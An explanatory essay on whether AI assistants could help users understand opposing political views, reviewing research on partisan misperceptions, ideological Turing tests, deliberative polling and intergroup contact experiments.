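# Can AI assistants be designed to increase users' understanding of opposing views?

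## What does it mean to understand an opposing view?

AI assistants are chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them many questions about politics, including some about what the other side wants and why. People who guess at the answers often guess wrong. An assistant could make their guesses better or worse, and it could also nudge them toward one side while explaining the other. Some of the evidence on whether a designer can improve users' guesses without changing their opinions comes from political scientists and psychologists, who studied conversations between opponents long before chatbots could hold one. The rest comes from newer experiments with chatbots.

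Suppose Marta, who supports a carbon tax (a charge on fuels in proportion to the carbon dioxide they release), asks an assistant why anyone would oppose one. She expects to hear that opponents deny climate change. The assistant answers that some do, but that others accept the science and object to the cost for people who drive long distances, or doubt that the government would give the money back. Marta finds this clear and ends the conversation.

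That minute could have affected her in several ways. She may now have a more accurate idea of what the tax's opponents believe, which is accurate understanding. She may merely feel that she understands them, which is felt understanding and may be mistaken. She may like them more, support the tax less, or be more willing to talk to one of them. These are five separate outcomes, and a study that reports a change in one does not show whether the other four changed.

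### Checking guesses against surveys

Researchers usually measure how accurately people understand an opposing view by asking members of one party what they think, asking members of the other party to predict the answers, and calling the difference misperception. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, for example, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked Democrats and Republicans six questions about environmentally friendly consumption, with answers from 1 to 5. Democrats predicted that the average Republican would oppose green products, when the average Republican moderately supported them. Republicans' predictions about Democrats were much more accurate.

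The errors look large by this method. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,100 Americans for More in Common's *The Perception Gap*, and each party thought that almost twice as many of its opponents held "extreme" views as actually did. According to the broadcaster VOA's report on the survey, 85% of Republicans say that properly controlled immigration can be good for America, while Democrats expected about half, and 15% of Democrats think most police are bad people, while Republicans expected almost half. More in Common's *What We Get Wrong About Each Other* reports a larger gap. Democrats estimated that 35% of Republicans agree that Americans have a responsibility to learn from their past, but 93% do. People also misjudge who their opponents are. In a survey that *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* cites, respondents guessed that 38% of Republicans earn over $250,000 a year, when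 the true figure was 2.2%.

These numbers may overstate how badly people misunderstand the other side. In the YouGov survey, "extreme" means extreme in the eyes of the other party, as More in Common explains, so the survey doesn't count extremists in any absolute sense. People also overestimate the size of small groups in general, which probably explains some of the overestimate of rich Republicans. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, attribute this tendency to how people process proportions. And respondents who say that the other side wants something monstrous may only be expressing dislike. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* raises that concern and adds that researchers choose the questions and have good reason to pick ones where they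 expect big errors.

People's estimates of each party's views depend partly on how they are asked. In *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans’ policy attitudes*, Dias, Lelkes and Pearl (2024) gave people 20 tokens for each party, each representing one member, and asked them to spread the tokens along an 11-point scale of opinion on abortion, border control or guns. People who placed tokens put the parties about 5 points apart, while people who instead gave a single number for each party put them about 6 points apart. The real gap was between 3.0 and 3.7. In the study's representative sample, people who placed tokens overestimated the extremity of the average opponent about as often as they underestimated it, but they showed each party, including their own, as less than half as varied as it is. They also tended to place the extreme tokens first, which suggests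 that a quick single guess captures the first stereotype that comes to mind. If opinion on carbon taxes is similar to opinion on abortion and guns, Marta's most likely mistake is to assume that the opponents all think alike.

### Stating the other side's case

Knowing how many people hold a view is different from knowing why they hold it. Someone could memorize the polling on carbon taxes and still be unable to give one reason for opposing them that an opponent would recognize as their own.

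The ideological Turing test is meant to test whether someone understands the reasons behind an opposing view. To pass, a person must state the view as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold it. The name comes from Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological version on Econlib (2011) after the economist Paul Krugman remarked that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives cannot explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question everyone for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

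Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) tested the idea experimentally in *The Ideological Turing Test*. They recruited 600 people in Britain from both sides of three disputes (veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit) and had each of them write three reasons for their own side and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how far they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. A reason written for the opposing side passed if raters on that side agreed with it at least as much as with the average reason written by their own side. About 54% passed on vaccines, about 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

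Those rates depend on how much agreement the researchers required. When they counted only ratings of "agree" or "strongly agree", the rate for vegans speaking for meat-eaters fell from 71% to 32%. The vegans were hardly to blame for the drop, since non-vegans were also lukewarm about the reasons that other non-vegans gave.

Experimental History ran a version with Americans, using data from 2019. It had 902 Democrats and Republicans write at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party, with half writing truthfully and half pretending to belong to the other party. Another 746 partisans, who were offered a bonus for correct answers, tried to pick out the fakes and did no better than chance, even with statements supposedly from their own side. A statistical model got about 70% right, so the fake statements did differ from the real ones in ways that human readers missed. In *The straw man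 effect* (2022), by contrast, Mike Yeomans had partisans on both sides of the American health care debate describe the most common arguments for and against Obamacare, and they imitated their opponents poorly. Experimental History suggests that the results may differ because the studies covered different issues, or because listing arguments is different from writing a whole statement.

The economist Noah Smith argued on his blog Noahpinion (2014) that someone could easily pass an ideological Turing test without understanding the opposing view. He reproduced a defense of an axiom of Austrian economics from a website, admitted that it made no sense to him, and bet that with a little rewording it would fool an Austrian economist. A person who can only recite should fail under follow-up questions, so *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* proposes very long debates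 in front of experts, with no rhetorical tricks and nothing that makes the other side look irrational. Hardly anyone could run such a test on ordinary users. Smith's objection is also stronger now that anyone can have an AI assistant write the recitation, so a test of what a user has learned has to take place without the assistant.

A writer can also pass while feeling contempt for the other side. Before the rating, Brand and colleagues removed the insults that many writers had included in their opponents' reasons. One writer had called vaccine refusers idiots for fearing that they would become magnetic, but the raters saw only a first-person statement of the fear.

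### Feelings, opinions and choices

Researchers can easily measure whether people feel they understand an opposing view by asking them, but the answers are a poor guide to accuracy. The writers in the Experimental History study predicted how many readers they would fool, and their predictions were not reliably related to their results. Brand and colleagues found that people who said they often read about a topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass. Few people like to describe themselves as closed-minded, and someone who has just finished a study about understanding can tell which answer the researchers hope for. Feeling understood *by* the other side is different from feeling that you understand them. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) asked participants whether they "felt heard and understood" by a conversation partner.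 A yes is weak evidence that either person could describe the other's view.

The standard measure of warmth is the feeling thermometer, which *Why partisans feel hated* also treats as the usual measure of partisan animosity. People rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarization is the gap between the two ratings, so someone who gives her own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55. The gap can shrink because she feels warmer toward the other party or colder toward her own, and you can't tell which from the gap alone. You also can't tell from a rating of 20 whether she was thinking of the other party's senators or of neighbors who vote for it.

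Users rate their opinion on a scale, for example from 1 (strongly oppose the tax) to 7 (strongly support it), before and after the conversation. A change in the rating is hard to interpret because a user may have shifted for sound reasons, after hearing a good objection for the first time, or may have been steered by a slanted answer. An exercise meant only to build understanding can also change opinions. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 people argue an assigned side. Those who argued the side opposite their own became less hostile to it, and their own stance also moved.

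People readily say they are willing to talk to opponents, so the better studies make them act on it. Lira Luttges and colleagues had people choose between three minutes of conversation with a real member of the other party and three minutes of reflection on their own death, and held them to their choice. In the control group, 61% chose the conversation. Wang and Cohn (2025), in *Affective Polarization*, measured the same reluctance by asking how much money people wanted for an anonymous chat. According to Frawley-Panyard (2026), in *Can Knowing the Truth Bring Us Closer Together*, they wanted about a dollar more for ten minutes with an opponent than with a fellow partisan. A real choice is harder to fake than a survey answer, but it doesn't show whether people agreed to talk because they were curious or because they wanted to win.

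Suppose a survey finds that 30% of the carbon tax's opponents deny climate change (all numbers here are invented). Marta guesses 70% before her conversation with the assistant and 40% afterward, so her error falls from 40 points to 10. Her support for the tax stays at 6 out of 7, and her warmth toward its opponents stays at 20 degrees on the thermometer. She may even have a better-informed reason to dislike them, because she now thinks most of them know what is happening to the climate and still won't pay.

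Correcting people's beliefs about their opponents may do little to make them like those opponents more, which is discouraging for anyone who values accuracy only for that purpose. Wang and Cohn's participants first rated their own party about 20% higher on competence and trustworthiness, although the two parties had done equally well on tests of both. Seeing the test results shrank that belief gap by more than 60%. Participants still felt much warmer toward their own party, though the extra pay they wanted for talking to an opponent fell by about 30%. In *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024) changed what 2,846 Americans believed about the other party's make-up and opinions, but found no consistent effect on animosity.

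### Reading an experiment

Marta's guess improved by 30 points, but that alone does not show that the assistant improved it, because people's guesses about their opponents vary anyway. Dias and colleagues surveyed the same people repeatedly and found that their perceptions of the other party were highly variable. A news release on the work, *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024), reports swings of 16 to 23 points from one survey to the next.

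In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly assign people to a treatment (here, the conversation) or to a control group, which gets something else or nothing. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in every other respect, so if they clearly differ afterward, the treatment caused the difference. The choice of control matters. In one of the experiments by Lira Luttges and colleagues, some Democrats talked with a chatbot that spoke as a Republican, others discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot, and a third group played the video game Space Invaders. The cats-and-dogs group is there to rule out the possibility that any pleasant chat with a machine puts people in a generous mood.

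Warmth toward Republicans averaged 29.2 degrees after the political conversation and 17.0 after the one about cats and dogs. To compare this 12.2-degree difference with results on other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary around their average. Here the standard deviation is about 21, so the effect size, written *d*, is 12.2 / 21, or 0.58. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A large *d* can be a small change in everyday terms if people's answers varied little.

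People also drop out. Argyle and colleagues paired 1,574 people to discuss gun regulation, and only 44% were in chats that ran to the planned length. Counting only those who stayed is risky, because a treatment that drives away the most irritable people leaves a calm group behind and looks successful. The intention-to-treat effect is instead the average effect on everyone randomly assigned to the treatment, including those who never received it. If 100 people get access to an assistant, 50 use it and gain 6 points each, and the rest gain nothing, the intention-to-treat effect is 3 points. That understates the assistant's effect on willing users, but it is closer to what a company would see after a public launch.

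Experiments with chatbots also depend on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the conversation starts and that users normally never see. Lira Luttges and colleagues used a short prompt that told the model to answer as a typical member of the other party and left it to fill in the opinions. With different instructions, the same model might argue, interview the user or quietly favor one side, so any finding about a chatbot applies to the model and its prompt together.

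### Why understand people one still disagrees with?

There are reasons to understand an opposing view even if you never come to agree with it, and some of them are practical. If Marta wants her tax to pass, she has to persuade some of its opponents, and a lecture on climate science won't persuade someone who accepts the science but worries about the price of diesel. Misunderstanding also makes compromise harder, because, as Dias and colleagues note in their token study, a deal looks impossible to anyone who thinks everyone in the other party holds the same view. Caplan thinks understanding also bears on what is true, because it counts somewhat against a position when people can explain it correctly and still reject it. Argyle and colleagues draw on democratic theorists who value reciprocity, a willingness to grant opponents the same right to speak and be heard that you want for yourself.

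Some views, however, may not deserve a sympathetic hearing. Giving a patient and attractive account of a view that denies some people equal standing can make it seem respectable, and it means asking those people to sympathize with people who despise them. More in Common, which calls its findings good news, has had to answer a version of this complaint and states that it rejects racist and hateful views. Suspicion of the other side may also be warranted. *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy* argues that partisans underestimate each other's commitment to democracy, but it grants that Democrats who watched some Republicans storm the Capitol had good reason to suspect anti-democratic values among some Republican voters.

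The objection is strong against warmth as a goal but much weaker against accuracy. An accurate account of a hateful movement covers the hatred, how many supporters share it, and what else draws people in. Readers can learn all of this without liking the movement. The objection does apply to the ideological Turing test, because Caplan's standard requires the opposing case at its most persuasive, and for a hateful view, an answer that passes is propaganda.

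## What do deliberative polls show?

A deliberative poll is a way to find out what people would think about a policy if they had time to study it and discuss it with people who disagree. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in the 1980s, and researchers have since run about 160 of these polls worldwide. They are a good source of evidence on whether talking to opponents helps, because organizers bring opponents together for days and survey them before and after.

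The organizers first survey a random sample of people on specific proposals. They then send participants a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which an advisory committee with members from different sides has checked for balance and accuracy. The participants meet in one place, usually for a long weekend, and are randomly divided into small groups. In each group, a trained moderator works through the competing arguments without hinting at an opinion. Each group also agrees on questions, which experts with opposing views answer in front of all the participants. At the end, the participants privately answer the first questionnaire again. Some polls also have a control group that answers the questionnaire both times but takes no part in between. Citizens' assemblies end with joint recommendations, but the organizers of a deliberative poll never ask participants to agree.

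*Deliberative Distortions?* places most ordinary political talk near the bottom of a scale that runs from empty chatter to an ideal exchange in which people hear and answer every argument. Most people also have little reason to study the issues beforehand. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, attributes this to "rational ignorance." A voter whose opinion is one among millions gains little by studying trade policy, but the same voter's opinion counts for much more in a group of a dozen.

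### America in One Room

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe America in One Room, a national poll that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019. The survey organization NORC recruited them from a nationally representative panel, along with a control group of 844. Over a long weekend, the participants discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They stayed in the same groups of about 13 throughout, and all but three people stayed to the end. Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).

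Fishkin and colleagues focus on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties at the start. For each one, at least 15% of Democrats stood at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, and most members of each party who took a position leaned toward their own party's extreme. The researchers report that the parties moved closer on 22 of the 26, and they treat 19 of those changes as significant, including one where the gap did not shrink significantly but Republicans crossed over to the Democrats' side. The control group barely moved. The average gap across all 26 proposals fell from about 3.9 points to 3.0, so the parties were still far apart afterward.

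| Proposal | Gap before | Gap after | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take fewer refugees | 3.8 | 2.3 | Republicans toward opposition, Democrats further into it |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare) | 5.7 | 3.9 | Republicans away from repeal |
| Give every newborn a government bond ("baby bonds") | 4.1 | 2.2 | Both against, Democrats much more |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 5.1 | 3.8 | Both against, Democrats more |
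| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 2.9 | 2.4 | Both in favor, Republicans more |
| Repeal the estate tax | 2.3 | 2.2 | Neither much |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 1.7 | 1.9 | Neither much |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.1 | 3.3 | Both slightly against |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 4.6 | 5.0 | Republicans slightly against |

The gap grew on the last three, though not by a statistically significant amount. Where it shrank, both parties had sometimes moved in the same direction. Republican support for taking fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition rose from 58% to 75%, so the gap narrowed only because Republicans moved further. Democratic support for baby bonds fell from 62% to 21%, while Republicans became even more opposed. The parties came significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had divided them less sharply.

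The people who started at 0 or 10 moved inward on all 26 polarized proposals. Some would have done so by chance when they filled in the form again, since people at either end of the scale can only move inward. Fishkin and colleagues addressed most of this concern by comparing the changes with those in the control group, and they still found a significant difference on every proposal.

Participants also warmed to the other party. On the 0-to-100 thermometer, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings hardly changed. Participants' ratings of their own party moved by less than three degrees, so affective polarization fell (by about 11 degrees among Democrats and 16 among Republicans) almost entirely because they liked the other party more. Participants with the most extreme opinions tended to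 warm the most, though the most extreme group of Republicans had only ten people.

These results all concern opinions and feelings. Fishkin and colleagues don't report whether Democrats left Dallas better able to say what Republicans believe and why they believe it.

### What participants learn

A Danish poll on the euro comes closer to showing accurate understanding of opposing views. *How deliberation makes better citizens* (Hansen and Normann Andersen, 2007) reports that 364 Danes who met to discuss whether Denmark should join the single currency came to know more about the subject. According to *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*, an overview from Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, they learned arguments they disagreed with as well as ones they agreed with, and retained the knowledge three months later. Knowing the other side's arguments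 would help Marta, the carbon tax supporter, even though it wouldn't tell her which of them her opponents care about.

Some of the participants' learning happened before they met. *Knowledge Gain and Attitude Change During a Deliberative Poll* (2022) quotes Hansen's estimate that about a third of the Danes learned both before and during the event, slightly under a third only before it, and slightly under a third only during it. Some gains also start from a low level of knowledge. Although scores on a nine-question quiz improved in a 2007 poll across the European Union, openDemocracy's *On knowledge and democracy* points out that one group's question for the experts after three days was what role the European Parliament plays in the EU.

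In June 2025, 175 Pennsylvania voters met in Philadelphia for a smaller version of America in One Room, with 502 people in a control group. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab reports in *America in One Room* (2025) that the share of participants who said they respect the point of view of people who strongly disagree with them rose from 72% to 91%. The share who said such people have good reasons, but that the side opposing them has better ones, rose from 30% to 45%. Afterward, 93% said they had learned a lot about people very different from themselves. These answers measure how well participants felt they understood others. The lab's summary includes neither a test of their actual understanding nor the control group's answers.

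Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides*, the announcement of the results, lists as its first key finding that support for more low-skilled work visas doubled from 25% to 50%. This is less encouraging than it looks, because the gap between the parties grew from 32 points to 40. Support rose from 41% to 69% among Democrats and from 9% to 29% among Republicans. Support for carbon pricing was only 34% at the end.

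The lab's other recent polls have had less to do with party disputes. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an October 2025 poll in which 254 people discussed rules for AI systems that make decisions about things like jobs and housing. The next month, 503 people in the United States and India met online to discuss AI agents, according to Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI*. In 2026, the lab helped organize a roundtable on policy questions ahead of the midterm elections. Stanford CDDRL's *NextGen Roundtable* describes the event but doesn't give results.

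### Which ingredient does the work?

Participants in a deliberative poll receive a briefing and have moderated discussions with experts and people who disagree with them. They are also flattered that someone paid their way to a hotel to hear their opinion. Any of these could be the reason they change their minds.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, separated some of them by changing the schedule. Their poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, covered whether to expand the airport and whether towns should share the property tax revenue from new commercial developments. The researchers randomly chose which groups would discuss which issue first, and surveyed everyone after the first session. According to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by a research center that specializes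 in randomized trials, people who had discussed revenue sharing changed their opinions of it dramatically, while people who had not yet discussed it did not change at all. Both sets of people had accepted the same invitation, received the same briefing on both issues and chatted with the same people between sessions, so the difference must come from the session. But the session included both small-group discussion and questions to experts, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

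Discussing the airport had a smaller effect, probably because people had already heard the arguments. The region's main newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year but had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. People in Dallas changed their views on immigration a lot, even though it is a national controversy. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to partisans having heard plenty about such issues, but mostly from one side.

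They also cite the New Haven result, together with an experiment in Tanzania, as evidence that information alone changes few opinions. Evidence from Europe is less clear. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) analyzed Europolis, a 2009 poll near Brussels in which 348 people from across the EU discussed immigration and climate change. Support for strong climate measures rose from 5.9 to 6.7 on a 10-point scale between the first interview and the end of the event, but more than half of that rise had happened by the time people arrived. The discussions at the event could not have caused this early rise, but the briefing people had already received, the knowledge that they would soon discuss the subject with strangers, or the approaching European election could have.

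Sanders then tested five explanations for the changes: the kind of people who attended, what they learned, how good the discussions were, pressure to conform, and the influence of experts, politicians, documents and fellow participants. The results did not support any of them. Gains in knowledge did not reliably predict changes of opinion, although they had in earlier polls. Four of the 72 effects Sanders estimated in the main tests were statistically significant, which is about what chance alone would produce. But the measures were crude. Sanders had to rely on participants' own ratings of the discussions and the experts, so the tests could have missed a real cause.

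Fishkin and colleagues attribute much of the effect of deliberation to participants being taken seriously. Drawing on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, they argue that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their views to others and believe those views will matter. I have no objection to the psychology, but America in One Room had no comparison group that heard the same arguments without these expectations, or without a moderator.

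Larry Diamond, one of the researchers, gave Stanford News (2021) a simpler explanation: participants got to know one another and developed empathy. The immigration discussions fit that account. Many participants described the situations of relatives or acquaintances without legal status, and the parties came significantly closer on all five polarized immigration proposals.

### Objections and replies

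People who will give up a weekend to discuss policy with strangers may be unusually willing to change their minds. In New Haven, 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed took part. Europolis invited 600 people, and the 348 who came were better educated and more interested in politics than the control group. Sanders reweighted them to resemble the control group and found similar effects, but weighting can't correct for differences in open-mindedness, which nobody measured. America in One Room has the same weakness, since its participants had to be willing to travel to Dallas. The New Haven comparison avoids this problem because the people in both halves had attended, though its result may still not apply to people who would have stayed at home.

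Someone also has to write the briefing and decide which arguments to include. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), which uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging chatbots, concedes that nobody can make that choice from a "view from nowhere". Some results might suggest bias. Europolis, which the European Community funded, left its participants more favorable to the EU, and Republicans in Dallas moved toward the Democratic position on all five immigration proposals. But Democrats in Dallas became less supportive of baby bonds, the $15 minimum wage and free college tuition, and in Pennsylvania their support for requiring photo identification to vote rose from 48% to 57%. The polls clearly don't push people toward one party on everything, but these results don't establish whether any particular briefing was fair.

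Participants may also give the answers they think a reasonable person should give. The questionnaire is private and nobody has to announce a final opinion, which protects participants from group pressure. Sanders checked whether people moved toward their group's average, and found a significant effect in that direction on only one of eight measures. But the organizers do see the questionnaires, and after a weekend devoted to mutual respect, participants may be reluctant to report that they feel none. The Pennsylvania answers about respect are therefore more suspect than the ones about nuclear power.

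The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to push groups toward more extreme versions of their existing views, because members hear mostly their own side's arguments and adjust to one another. Fishkin and colleagues reply that mixed groups, balanced materials and private answers remove most of the cause. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) reports the result described in its title from a large randomized experiment that also used small groups. The Democrats whose views on refugees hardened may be a mild case of what Sunstein predicts, or they may have heard better arguments for the view they already held. Mixed groups also have other problems. Andersen and Hansen's article on the Danish poll reports self-interest and domination in the discussions, and in Pennsylvania a fifth of participants did not agree that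 members of their group had taken part about equally.

Cost is a harder objection to answer. Transporting and housing 526 people is expensive, and they are a tiny part of the electorate. Fishkin and colleagues hope to reach more people with video discussions, some of them run by an automated moderator. But *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* acknowledges that the findings on polarization came from people who met face to face.

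### What could an assistant copy?

An assistant could easily supply the briefing. It could set out the arguments for and against a carbon tax in as much detail as Marta wants, answer her questions at once, and keep her opinion private. It could also do part of the moderator's job by bringing up an argument she has skipped. A committee with members from both sides could vet its answers on common topics, as such committees now vet briefings. The panel of experts is harder to replace. Its members can correct each other, but a single model writes both sides of the argument and may give both the same slant.

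In the New Haven experiment, the briefing booklet had little effect until people discussed it, which suggests that an assistant that only presents arguments may have little effect too. An assistant that also answers questions falls somewhere between a booklet and a discussion, and the experiment did not test anything in that range.

Above all, a user talking to an assistant doesn't face people who disagree with her. In a small group, Marta might sit next to a man who drives 60 miles to work and would pay the tax every day. He can tell her that she has misunderstood him, and she has to answer him knowing that they will be at the same table tomorrow. She may also change his mind. An assistant can describe such a man, but it wouldn't pay the tax itself, and she can end the conversation whenever she likes. This may be one reason the parties came no closer together when Hewitt and colleagues had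 people discuss proposals from earlier deliberative polls with chatbots, although opinions moved in broadly similar directions.

The man at Marta's table is a real opponent of the tax, but he may be nothing like most people who oppose it, and a dozen people can't show her how common his view is. An assistant with good survey data could show her how common it is.

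## Does contact between political opponents help?

The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) that contact between groups reduces prejudice under the right conditions. Researchers usually list four conditions for this "contact hypothesis": equal status in the situation, a shared goal, cooperation to reach it, and support from an authority or local custom. Allport expected casual contact to do harm, writing "The more contact the more trouble" (quoted in Paluck, Green and Green, *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, 2019). A deliberative poll comes close to meeting the four conditions. When Democrats and Republicans meet elsewhere, they usually want opposite things from the next election, which makes the shared-goal condition harder to meet.

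In *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (2006), the psychologists Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies of many kinds of groups, with about 250,000 participants in 38 countries. They found that people with more contact were less prejudiced in 94% of the samples. The average correlation between contact and prejudice was about −0.21 (0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Contact was associated with less prejudice even where Allport's conditions were missing, and usually with less prejudice toward the whole group, not only the members someone had met.

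In *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, Pettigrew and Tropp (2008) tested three explanations: contact teaches people about the other group, makes them less anxious about meeting its members, and increases their empathy. Lira Luttges and colleagues note that lower anxiety and greater empathy mattered more than knowledge. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes contact will leave people better informed about their opponents.

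Most of this evidence can't show that contact reduces prejudice. Only 5% of the 515 studies were experiments, and less prejudiced people are more likely to seek out contact. Paluck and colleagues therefore searched hundreds of studies for those that randomly assigned people to face-to-face contact and measured the results at least a day later. They found 27. Contact helped in 24 of them, and the average effect was 0.39 standard deviations. But the larger studies tended to find smaller effects, which is what you would expect if researchers tend not to publish small studies with disappointing results. The average effect was only 0.016 in the three studies whose researchers had committed to an analysis plan in advance, though three is a small number and none of them was about political parties. None of the 27 experiments varied Allport's conditions, so they can't settle whether contact needs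 those conditions to work.

*Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) combines results from 41 preregistered experiments with 39,623 participants in 23 countries, counting only the outcomes that researchers had named in advance as the main ones. The average effect of contact was 0.08 standard deviations, about the same as raising the share of people who answer "yes" to a question from 50% to 54%. Contact had more effect on how people responded to the individuals they had met than on how they responded to the group as a whole. In Iraq, for example, Christians who played on mixed football teams were 49 percentage points more likely to be training with Muslims six months later, but no more likely to go to a mixed social event.

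Contact helped more in online experiments than in others, by about 0.25 standard deviations, and six of the seven online experiments paired political opponents. Perhaps people find typing to an opponent less stressful than sitting across from one. Online participants may also find it easier to guess what the researchers hope to hear.

### What should opponents talk about?

Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls of about 12 minutes. In their first experiment, all 478 participants talked with an opponent about their idea of a perfect day, but the researchers told only some of them which party their partner supported. Those who knew rated the other party's voters 9 degrees warmer afterward than those who didn't (*d* = 0.34). Since everyone had the same kind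 of conversation, the difference came from knowing that their partner was an opponent. The difference had disappeared three months later.

In a second experiment, with 338 people, some pairs instead discussed what they liked about their own party, and others what they disliked about their partner's. The perfect-day conversation again made people warmer (*d* = 0.41), but neither political topic had a detectable effect on warmth. People who had explained what they liked about their own party felt much less listened to, while those who had criticized each other's parties were more convinced that the two sides should talk. Even the perfect-day conversations did not make people more supportive of bipartisan lawmaking or less willing to vote for candidates of their own party who violated democratic norms.

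These results raise doubts about the approach of organizations such as Braver Angels, which encourages Americans to discuss their disagreements across party lines. But Santoro and Broockman's pairs were untrained strangers talking without a moderator, so the results may not apply to moderated workshops.

Political conversation has also had better results in other studies. In *We Need to Talk*, Levendusky and Stecula (2021) had mixed groups discuss an article about how much the two parties agree on, and the participants disliked the other party less for at least a week. The article itself may have caused part of this effect. Rossiter and Carlson, who point out that earlier experiments took place in favorable settings, had participants either discuss the 2020 presidential election online with an opponent or write an essay about it alone. Three days later, those who had talked with an opponent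 showed 0.36 standard deviations less animosity toward the other party.

Evidence also comes from programs outside the laboratory, like Germany Talks, which the news site Zeit Online started. It asks volunteers yes-or-no questions, such as whether Germany has accepted too many refugees, and matches people nearby who answer differently. The pairs then arrange their own meetings. DWIH New York's *ZEIT ONLINE Initiative Brings Together Liberals and Conservatives* reports that 600 pairs met in the first round. In the organizers' feedback surveys, 80% of participants in such events are happy with their conversation, according to My Country Talks' *Combat polarization around the world*. However, without a comparison group, volunteers' satisfaction is weak evidence that the meetings help.

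In the 2018 round, the organizers put two people in touch only if both accepted the match. *How In-Person Conversations Shape Political Polarization* (Fang, Heuser and Stötzer, 2023) compares people who accepted first and whose partners then accepted with those whose partners declined. Among the 748 whose partner disagreed with them on many issues, a partner's acceptance reduced hostility and negative stereotypes by about 0.27 standard deviations a week after the official meeting date, but did not bring their political views closer together. A bad meeting could cancel or even reverse the benefit. Some participants were matched with like-minded people, and those conversations made their views more extreme. Partners read a short introduction before deciding, so their choices weren't random, and the researchers could adjust only for what the introduction contained.

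The strongest evidence for political conversation comes from *Breaking the Bubble* (Blattner and Rasocha, 2025), which recruited people in Brazil through advertisements that did not mention politics. The study offered R$104, about twice the daily minimum wage, for an unmoderated video call of at least 30 minutes about policy with someone from the other side. The control group watched a video about cooking or travel. The conversation reduced affective polarization by about 0.4 standard deviations. Participants also chose who would receive a real cash transfer, and the share who preferred a well-off person on their own side to a poor person on the other fell from 11% to 4%. Some of the effect on warmth faded, but hostility was still lower three months later.

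Several differences could explain why political conversation worked in Brazil and Germany but not for Santoro and Broockman:

- **Topic.** They asked people to defend or attack a party because that was the one subject on which the pairs were sure to disagree. Conversations about particular policies give opponents a chance to discover that they agree on something.
- **Time.** Their political conversations lasted roughly 14 to 18 minutes, while more than 40% of the Brazilians assigned to a conversation stayed for over an hour.
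- **Comparison.** Their control group had also enjoyed a chat with a stranger, which is a harder standard to beat than a cooking video.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) supports the explanation about topic. The experiment used chatbots as conversation partners to vary the partner's party and opinion separately. People who talked to an opponent who agreed with them on an issue felt about 4 degrees warmer toward the other party than people who talked to an agreeing partner from their own party. Those whose opponent disagreed with them felt about 2 degrees warmer than the same comparison group.

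### Does it matter how they meet?

Allport's conditions do seem to help when researchers vary them directly. In an earlier study in India, Lowe randomly assigned men from different castes to play cricket together or against each other. Those with teammates from other castes later chose about 50% more players from other castes for a future team. Playing against other castes seemed to make relations worse, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure. Paying the men for their individual performance made teammates compete with one another but did not cancel the benefit, apparently because their shared goal made up for some rivalry.

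In an experiment in Mexico that Lowe also reviews, Greene and colleagues had supporters of different parties answer trivia questions together for ten minutes. The researchers gave some pairs equal status by telling them that both partners' answers would count equally toward their reward, and told others that only one partner's would count. Both versions made people more tolerant at first, but only the effect of equal status lasted.

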